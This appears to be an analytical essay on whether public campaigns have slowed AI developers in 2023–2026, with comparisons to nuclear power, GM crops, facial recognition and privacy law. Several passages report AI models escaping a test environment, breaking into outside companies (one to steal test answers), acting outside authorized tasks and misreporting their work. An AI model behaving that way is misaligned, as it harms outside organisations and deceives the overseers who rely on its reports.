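When Google left Maven in 2018, it faced no punishment comparable to what Anthropic faced for refusing the Pentagon's terms. On March 3, 2026, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Public support brought it some new customers, and Lee estimates that Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on February 27 and another 25% the next day. But Anthropic had already refused the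 Pentagon's terms by then, so this surge can't have caused the refusal.

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts split over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

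On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. A victory for Anthropic would make it less risky for other companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon would still not have to buy from a company that sets limits.

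## Open letters, voluntary commitments and calls to stop training

The employees who protested against military contracts wanted to limit what particular customers could do, while other campaigners have asked frontier developers to stop training more powerful models, at least for a time. No developer stopped when outsiders first demanded it in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, but only after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

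### Two letters in 2023

In an open letter on March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed the letter within a year.

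Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. None of them had signed the first letter. The first letter proposed halting their main work for six months, while the second called extinction risk a "global priority" without recommending any action.

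Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute acknowledged a year later, in *The Pause Letter* (2024), that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. But he noted that, since the letter, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, 28 countries had signed a declaration at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. The letter probably helped keep AI in the news while officials worked on these measures. The EU had proposed its Act two years before the letter, though, and ChatGPT had already caught governments' attention.

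The executives who signed the second letter may have added to the public's alarm, so their later promises to be careful are weak evidence that they were responding to public pressure.

### What companies promised

| Date | Who | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to the White House | Eight commitments, among them testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their risks |
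| September 2023 | Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia | The same |
| November 2023 | 28 countries at Bletchley Park | Cooperate on safe and responsible AI |
| May 2024 | 16 companies at a summit in Seoul | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and do not build or release models whose risks they cannot keep within set limits |
| July 2024 | Apple, to the White House | The same eight commitments |

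The Seoul commitments came closest to what the pause letter had demanded. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. But the companies still had to define those thresholds, in consultation with governments and others, and nobody could fine them for breaking the promise.

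### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models. They then checked whether each of the 16 companies had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it met each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

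| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. They did worst on their commitment to protect model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores they describe.

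The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security could still have scored zero if it said nothing about it. Secrecy is partly defensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Eight companies also automatically met all four indicators on labelling AI-generated images and audio because they did not make models that produce such content. This gave each of them 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score.

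The study can't show that the promises changed anything, because it doesn't compare the companies' conduct with what they would have done without them. All 16 companies met the indicator for describing what their models can do, which a company has to do to sell them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices better matched the commitments. If so, the highest scorers may have promised mostly what they were already doing.

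### A late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, checked whether companies had met their Seoul commitments when the frameworks were due in February 2025. It concluded that they had fallen short, according to a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments began in March 2025, when Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google did not publish a safety document on the model until about three weeks later, and a fuller one followed at the end of April. That summer PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, organised a protest of about 60 people outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, also organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its commitments.

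Google replied that it had kept its public commitments. The Seoul text required openness but set no deadline for a report on each model, so the lawmakers couldn't prove a breach. Their complaint was reasonable if, as most people would expect, a safety report should come out before the public starts using the product. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, which would have helped here.

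### Marches and hunger strikes

PauseAI took its name from the 2023 letter. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands two months after the letter appeared, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest funder, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. A separate American organisation, PauseAI US, lobbies Congress and forbids its volunteers to break the law. Its director, Holly Elmore, expelled two members who wanted to use civil disobedience. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which demanded a permanent ban on building AI that could match or surpass people in general.

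| Date | Action | Demand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI's protest and the lawmakers' letter | Google should honour its Seoul commitments | Google said it already had |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes outside Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London | Stop the race to build more dangerous AI | Neither company paused |
| February 2026 | March past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google | Slow down; let citizens' assemblies make binding decisions about AI | No known concession |
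| March 2026 | March to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco | Their leaders should commit to a pause | No commitment at the time |

Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic. Futurism reports that he returned in March 2026 with nearly 200 others for what an organiser called the largest AI safety protest in American history. The London march had about 300 people at its peak. Pull the Plug, which organised it with PauseAI, counted 500 over the day, including people at a discussion afterwards (Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*).

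Even 500 people are only about 0.006% of London's population. The Tea Party rallies that Madestam and colleagues studied attracted 0.16% of the average county's population, more than 25 times that share, and they influenced policy through an election, which an AI company's managers don't face. A hunger strike may draw more attention than its size would lead one to expect, but it gives a company a difficult choice only if many other people are watching, and few were.

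### Anthropic withdraws a promise to stop

Anthropic made the clearest decision against the campaigners' demands in the same week as the London march. In its responsible scaling policy, which dates from 2023, the company had promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. On February 24, 2026, it replaced this with a much weaker promise to delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

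Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that promises by one company made little sense while its competitors were racing ahead. This argument has some merit, because if Anthropic stopped alone, rivals that took fewer precautions might build the same model a few months later. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to stop is useful mainly when the company would lose a lot by stopping.

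Public concern didn't prevent Anthropic from changing its scaling policy, and hardly any voters would have known what a scaling policy was. Two days later the company refused the Pentagon's terms even though doing so hurt it badly, so it didn't always give up its principles to protect itself. The Pentagon's terms affected how one customer could use Claude, while a halt to training would have threatened the whole business.

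### The training pauses of summer 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI development |
| July 21 | OpenAI reveals that its models escaped a test environment and broke into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models |
| July 28 | More than 1,200 AI company employees publish a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
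| Late July | Anthropic reveals that its models entered the systems of three organisations without permission |
| August 14 | Anthropic says that its safeguards make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary |
| August 18 | OpenAI says that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back other work |
| By September 2 | Anthropic says that it too paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks |
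| September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). When training resumed, OpenAI continued to hold off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

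This was the first time leading developers had done roughly what the 2023 letter asked, although they paused for weeks rather than six months. The order of events suggests that the break-ins caused the pauses. Marches and hunger strikes had produced no pause in the previous year, but two companies paused soon after their models attacked outsiders. The most prominent political demand came too late to have caused OpenAI's pause. Altman was already talking about the pause in July, and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, as B360 Nepal reported.

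OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its safety framework committed it to pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk, and it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity. California's SB 53 had made such frameworks enforceable in January, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Public concern may have contributed indirectly to the pause through this law, which made it riskier for OpenAI to rewrite or ignore its framework. But $1 million is trivial compared with the cost of an idle training run, and OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework anyway.

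Staff were probably a stronger influence. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second break-in could have ruined the sale.

### The employees' letter

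"Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to deliberately slow AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one, with a third party to check that every company complied.

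According to a count from the day of publication, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Activism and company policy are even harder to separate in this letter than in the extinction statement. The signatories asked the US government to act, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, even though it looks like a staff revolt. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. A company can sincerely want a coordinated slowdown and also find it convenient that the government has to act next.

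Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was far too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of civilisation. Thezvi agreed that the vagueness was deliberate but defended it because it let people with different fears sign.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

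OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorized task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

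The decision was expensive enough that it is hard to dismiss as a stunt. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Investors had also been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so a company that wanted only to please them would have had reason to keep quiet.

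There is very little evidence that public pressure caused OpenAI's slowdown. OpenAI gave specific test results as its reason and did not mention protests or polls. Altman knew about the public's hostility, since he had told TIME a month earlier that "people are pretty negative on AI", as reported in ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). But any AI executive would have known about it in 2026, whatever had caused the slowdown. In the same interview, he said that OpenAI was slowing down "because we see these new risks".

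Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, gave a similar reason when he announced support for four California bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he said that OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of a recent jump in its models' capabilities. In June he had told Politico that strong safety rules might reverse public opposition to AI. Both explanations can be true, but Lehane had a reason to prefer the one about capabilities in public, because a company sounds more responsible if it says it changed its mind because of new evidence than if it says it was worried about its popularity.

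Public concern may still have made it riskier for OpenAI to release a bad model. If GPT-6.1 Astra had deceived its users or attacked another company, OpenAI would have had to explain why it had ignored its own tests. An election was five weeks away, and most voters already favoured more regulation. That risk would have been a good reason for caution, though no document or witness shows that OpenAI's managers considered it.

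OpenAI's restraint was also limited. Jackson notes that OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, although on the day OpenAI shelved its successor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson mainly objects that a private company decided all of this by itself. A competitor with the same test results could have released its model, and no American law would clearly have stopped it.

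### A lawsuit to stop development

Some campaigners have gone to court to seek a halt that the companies would not agree to voluntarily. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The 2023 extinction statement did not commit the executives who signed it to any action, but the plaintiffs are now using their words as evidence against their companies.

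The plaintiffs have a harder task than the families who sued over chatbots, because the catastrophe they fear has not happened. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally must show they have already lost money or property. They may do better if they can use the break-ins of July 2026, which had identifiable victims. A judge might also be reluctant to halt a whole industry while Congress is debating how to regulate it.

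The lawsuit came after the training pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't have influenced either. But if the case gets far enough that the companies have to hand over internal documents, those documents could show whether their managers discussed public opinion when making those decisions.

### What the campaigns may have gained

The best argument for the pause campaigns is that they have made milder demands look moderate. In 2023 mainly academics and outside critics supported slowing AI down. Three years later Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed a letter asking for the means to do it. Another signatory, an OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy, said it was the first such letter that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", which suggests that at least one signatory was comparing it with earlier, stronger demands.

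However, the signatories had their own reasons. They could see how quickly AI was taking over their work, and one of OpenAI's models had just attacked another company. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but that call came with the news that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. If PauseAI had never existed, many of the same people would probably have become alarmed in 2026. They might have found it harder to say so publicly if others hadn't already started the debate, but that is difficult to test.

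There is better evidence that the campaigns have found allies. PauseAI's London protests grew from a few dozen people to several hundred in eight months. The February march brought in illustrators worried about their livelihoods, a group opposed to data centers, and Pull the Plug, which was co-founded by someone who helped start the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. The lawmakers' letter shows that a small group can get elected politicians to repeat its complaint. In 2025, PauseAI also organised phone calls against the federal moratorium on state AI laws. The campaign against the moratorium succeeded, but much larger organisations were also involved.

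The breadth of this coalition could become a weakness, because a company could satisfy some of its members without pausing AI development. A musician at the London march told Transformer that he wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI, while PauseAI's leaders spoke about human extinction.

Critics of the campaigns can point out that they are small and that public dislike alone changed the companies little. In April 2026, Axios observed in *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* that growing hostility had not changed how AI executives talked about their products. Amodei was still predicting a serious employment crisis.

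They can also argue that predictions of extinction lead to violence. On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server and had briefly joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Five months earlier, OpenAI had told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to kill people at OpenAI's offices. The co-founder had by then fallen out with the group.

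Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young followers even without calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that groups asking for regulation or a pause are very different from those that want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring people's concerns was more likely to push some of them towards extremes. Two cases can't settle this disagreement, because nobody knows whether either man would have turned to violence without the campaigns, or how many others turned to peaceful protest instead of violence.

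The attack hurt the campaigners at first. When Elmore landed in Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, reporters wanted to ask her about the suspect. There is less evidence of a lasting backlash. AI company employees published their letter less than four months later, and the share of Americans who wanted more regulation was higher in October than before the attack.

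## Nuclear power, genetically modified crops, facial recognition and social media

Campaigners who want governments to restrain AI often point to earlier technologies that met public resistance. Germany closed its nuclear power plants, and the European Union stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops for several years. Three large American companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police, and California passed a privacy law that technology companies had fought. French and Japanese voters also turned against nuclear power, and most Americans want stricter privacy rules, but their governments changed policy much less.

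### Germany, France and Britain after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. Three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a five-month-old decision to let German reactors run longer. Eight of the country's 17 reactors shut down for good, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy scarce.

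Before the Fukushima accident, Merkel's government extended the lifetimes of Germany's nuclear reactors even though most Germans opposed it. *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) cites a 2010 poll for the German environment ministry in which 63% opposed longer lifetimes and 25% were in favour.

For a BBC poll in the summer of 2011, GlobeScan (2011) repeated questions it had asked in several countries in 2005. Opposition to building new reactors had risen by 17 points in both Germany (from 73% to 90%) and France (from 66% to 83%). The two countries differed much more on whether to close existing reactors.

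| Country | Wanted all reactors closed, 2005 | Same, 2011 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26% | 52% | Closed them all by 2023 |
| France | 16% | 25% | Closed one plant, in 2020 |
| Japan | 15% | 27% | Planned an exit in 2012, then dropped the plan |
| Britain | 23% | 15% | Continued to plan new reactors |

French governments faced less public pressure to close reactors than German ones did. Closing them would also have been harder, because nuclear power produced about three-quarters of France's electricity, compared with 27% of Germany's in 2009. President François Hollande, elected in 2012, promised to cut the French share to half by 2025, but his successor postponed the target and then abandoned it.

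Germans had also come to believe that they could do without nuclear power. Skea and colleagues report that in 1991, 60% expected it to be a major source of energy in 30 years, but by 2004 only 26% did. Having alternatives is not enough to make a government give up nuclear power, however. Britain depended less on it than Germany did, but the British government ordered a technical safety review and kept its plans for new reactors. In a 2011 British poll, 36% supported new reactors and 28% opposed them. Environmental groups in Britain were concentrating on fossil fuels.

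Merkel also faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg on March 27. The anti-nuclear Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24%, and her party lost power there after almost six decades (Associated Press, 2011). Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, estimated how her party would have done nationally if it had stayed pro-nuclear. They combined voters' views after the accident with how voters had seen each party's nuclear policy in 2010. In this simulation, 9% to 14% of the party's core supporters would have left it, costing it one to two percent of all voting intentions.

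These numbers show that Merkel had an electoral reason to change course, but Meyer and Schoen say they cannot determine whether it was her actual reason. Some of her party's supporters may also have changed their views in response to her decision. As a group, they moved from +1.5 in mid-2010 to −1.3 in March 2011 on a scale from −5 (close all plants immediately) to +5 (build more), but the March interviews on nuclear power began on the day she announced the suspension.

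A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had already passed a nuclear phase-out in Germany in 2002, which Merkel's government undid in 2010. Inside Story traces the anti-nuclear movement's first victories to the 1970s, when protests stopped a power plant at Wyhl and a reprocessing plant at Gorleben. *Energy Justice and Policy Change* (McCauley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) treats the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as a more important turning point than Fukushima. A later government might well have restored the phase-out even without Fukushima. The public reaction in 2011 probably brought the exit forward and made it much harder to reverse, because every major party then supported it.

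*Public Opinion on Nuclear Power in Japan after the Fukushima Disaster* (Earl, 2024) reports that Japanese polls in 2011 and 2012 often found close to 80% opposed to nuclear power. In September 2012 the governing party announced a plan to end nuclear power in the 2030s. It lost the December election to the Liberal Democrats, who dropped the plan and later restarted some reactors. Many Japanese who opposed nuclear power must have voted on other issues or not voted at all. Earl argues that pro-nuclear policy survived because of an alliance of national and local government, business and major media.

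In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) compared 12 democracies in the two years after the accident. They suggest, as a hypothesis for other researchers to test, that a disaster is more likely to change policy when intense protest matches existing public opinion and has the backing of major political allies. Germany fits this hypothesis well, partly because Merkel's party feared losing the Greens as a possible coalition partner.

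### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

Utilities in the United States had nearly stopped ordering nuclear plants before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, which is often given as the reason the country stopped building them. Orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. The public supported the industry for most of that period. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, points out that polls showed about two-to-one support for new plants through 1978, and that voters in half a dozen states rejected limits on construction in 1976.

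Slower growth in electricity demand explains much of the fall in orders. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Nathan Hultman, shows that demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s and by about 3% later in the decade. By 1979 a nuclear plant took about 12 years to build. A utility that expected 7% growth would plan for demand to reach 225% of its starting level in that time, but at 3% it would reach only 143%. By the early 1980s utilities had far more capacity than they needed, and interest rates near 20% made expensive plants harder to finance. About 40% of all reactor cancellations came before 1979.

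*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that the Three Mile Island accident mattered much more. Companies abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. The paper also compares the United States after 1979 with a synthetic control, a mix of other countries weighted to resemble it before then. From the gap between the two, it estimates that the United States could have had about 200 more reactors without the accident.

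This method counts the effects of anything else that set the United States apart after 1979 as effects of the accident. For example, a 1978 law let independent companies compete to generate electricity, so investors rather than utility customers bore the risk of an overpriced plant. Utilities also eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, so they would have had to start ordering again, despite having too much capacity, for 200 more reactors to exist.

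Costs and weak demand therefore explain most of the missing reactor orders. The Three Mile Island accident and the stricter safety rules that followed probably led to the cancellation of some half-built plants, though surplus capacity and high interest rates hurt those plants in the same years. In 2024 the owner of the site's undamaged reactor agreed to restart it to supply Microsoft, as AI developers' demand for electricity grew.

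### Europe's turn against GM crops

Most Europeans knew little about GM food in the early 1990s, and when British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée in February 1996, it sold well. The next month, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. This gave people a reason to doubt officials who said GM food was safe, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. American shipments of GM soya arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not choose between them. In February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which added to a sense that biologists were going too far.

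| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Austria and Luxembourg ban a GM maize that the EU has approved |
| March 1998 | The British supermarket chain Iceland says it will remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food |
| Spring 1999 | Most large British supermarkets and several food manufacturers do the same |
| June 1999 | Five governments say they will block new EU approvals |
| May 2004 | The EU approves a GM crop again, after passing stricter rules on labelling and tracing |

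Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Environmental groups, consumer organisations, farmers and churches campaigned against GM food, and newspaper coverage became more hostile. The protests were mostly small. Activists also destroyed trial crops, often in secret, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Even without this destruction, companies would have run fewer trials once they could not get new crops approved.

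Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients quickly because they could switch suppliers. The ingredients made food slightly cheaper to produce but offered shoppers little, so a chain lost almost nothing by dropping them and risked losing customers to a rival if it kept them. Governments could see from the supermarkets' decisions that few voters would miss GM food. But Austria and Luxembourg had acted a year before any supermarket, so the chains strengthened a trend that had already started.

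The EU's voting rules let opposition in a few countries determine policy for the whole bloc. New approvals needed the support of a large majority of governments, weighted by population, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg together had enough votes to block one. In France, the Greens were part of the governing coalition, so opponents of GM crops also had allies in office.

Some American officials suspected that Europe was protecting its farmers from competition. Protectionism may have made European governments less willing to compromise, but it doesn't explain why Europe also rejected European companies' products. The maize that Austria banned came from Novartis, a Swiss company, and a British company had developed the tomato in the purée. BSE is a stronger rival explanation, because without it the campaigners might have found far fewer people ready to believe them.

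The United States had no comparable food scandal at the time. In 1992 federal regulators decided to treat most GM food like other food, without special labels. Farmers had planted GM soya widely before most consumers had heard of it. In a 1999 Gallup poll, about half of Americans supported biotechnology in farming and about four in ten opposed it. Opposition was lower than in Britain, but not by enough to explain such different outcomes.

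American buyers could also reject a GM crop when a few companies bought most of it. Around 2000, McDonald's and the large makers of frozen chips told farmers that they did not want GM potatoes, and Monsanto stopped selling them in 2001. No such small group of image-conscious brands bought most of the country's GM maize and soya, much of which became animal feed.

In 2018 European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But Europe continued to import GM soya for its farm animals because replacing it would have been expensive. The main scientific academies have found approved GM food no riskier to eat than conventional food, so the campaign's success is not evidence that campaigners' fears were justified.

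### Facial recognition after the murder of George Floyd

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, on May 25, 2020, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. On June 8 IBM told Congress it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its system. On June 11 Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed its use.

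Three announcements in four days are strong evidence that the protests determined the timing. The protests made the companies act on evidence they already had. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown that IBM's software, when asked to identify a person's sex, was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Amazon had resisted such criticism, and in 2019 a proposal that it stop selling facial recognition technology to governments got 2.4% of its shareholders' votes.

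Most Americans had not asked for a ban. In a 2019 Pew survey, 56% trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly. In 2021, 46% told Pew that widespread police use of the technology was a good idea for society, and 27% called it a bad one. Activists, helped by a focusing event, won these concessions without majority support, during a few weeks when being seen to help the police was unusually damaging to a company.

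The pauses also cost the companies little. IBM had a small share of the market, and Microsoft had already turned down at least one police customer. Police departments could still buy the technology from specialised companies such as Clearview AI.

| Who | Concession | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | One-year pause on police use, June 2020 | Extended indefinitely in 2021; in 2024 the Justice Department disclosed an FBI project using Amazon's image software |
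| Microsoft | No sales to US police without a national law | Rules for one of its AI services repeated the ban in 2024 |
| IBM | No general-purpose facial recognition | Signed a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching |
| San Francisco | Banned use by city agencies, May 2019 | Police asked other forces to run searches for them |
| New Orleans | Banned police use, December 2020 | Allowed it for violent crimes in 2022 |
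| Virginia | Required legislators' approval for local police use, 2021 | Replaced by a more permissive law in 2022 |

Amazon said the FBI project did not break its promise. San Francisco passed its ban a year before Floyd's death, so the protests of 2020 can't explain it. It was the first of more than a dozen American cities to pass one, usually at the urging of civil liberties groups. New Orleans and Virginia loosened their rules after rising violent crime became a more pressing concern for many voters. Congress never passed the national law that Microsoft had said it was waiting for.

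### Cambridge Analytica and a California ballot measure

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to share it. Users called for a boycott under the slogan "Delete Facebook", but Facebook reported 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada both that spring and summer.

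California passed a broad privacy law three months after the scandal, though the campaign for it had begun earlier. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had proposed a ballot measure in 2017 and spent about $3 million promoting it. Facebook, Google and three telecommunications companies each gave $200,000 to defeat it. Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April, when Congress was questioning its chief executive about Cambridge Analytica. In May Mactaggart submitted 629,000 signatures, far more than he needed.

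He then offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a satisfactory law by June 28. Legislators replaced the text of AB 375, a narrower privacy bill that had stalled the year before under industry lobbying. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and the governor signed it on the deadline. The law gave Californians the right to see the personal data that companies held about them, have it deleted and stop its sale.

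Few cases show more clearly why legislators acted. A bill had failed when the public wasn't paying attention, but legislation under the same number passed with no opposing votes when the alternative was a ballot measure. Companies accepted it because they expected voters to approve the measure, and a law passed by voters would have been much harder to amend. In return, the law let people sue only over certain data breaches, while the measure would have let them sue over many kinds of violation.

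The scandal probably made a victory at the polls look more likely and the industry's opposition look worse. But without Mactaggart's money and California's ballot system, it might have led only to hearings, as it did in Washington. The European Union's privacy law also took effect that May, so large companies were already building some of the tools that California required.

Congress has passed no general privacy law, although 72% of Americans told Pew in 2023 that they wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data, and only 7% wanted less. A House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but it never reached the floor. California's leaders objected that it would override their state's stronger law. Support for regulating AI in 2026 was no higher than this long-standing support for privacy rules, and federal AI bills have run into the same dispute over whether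 federal law should override state law.

### Conditions that recur

Each success followed a focusing event, but the event did not have to involve the technology. BSE came from cattle feed, not genetically modified crops, and facial recognition played no part in George Floyd's death. Both events damaged trust in the institutions that vouched for the technology or used it. A focusing event wasn't enough by itself, since Fukushima changed little in Britain and the Cambridge Analytica scandal led to no federal law.

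| Case | Who could say no | Substitute | Allies in power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear power | National government | Renewables, coal and gas | Greens in state governments | All plants closed |
| French nuclear power | National government | Little that was ready | Greens in coalition, 2012–14 | One plant closed |
| GM crops in Europe | Supermarkets; a minority of governments | Conventional crops | Greens in several governments | No approvals for years |
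| Police facial recognition | Sellers, cities and states | Other sellers; ordinary police work | City councils | Some limits, partly reversed |
| Privacy in California | Voters, through a ballot measure | Advertising that uses less data | Some legislators | Law passed |
| Privacy in Congress | Nobody without a new federal law | The same | Members of both parties | No general law |

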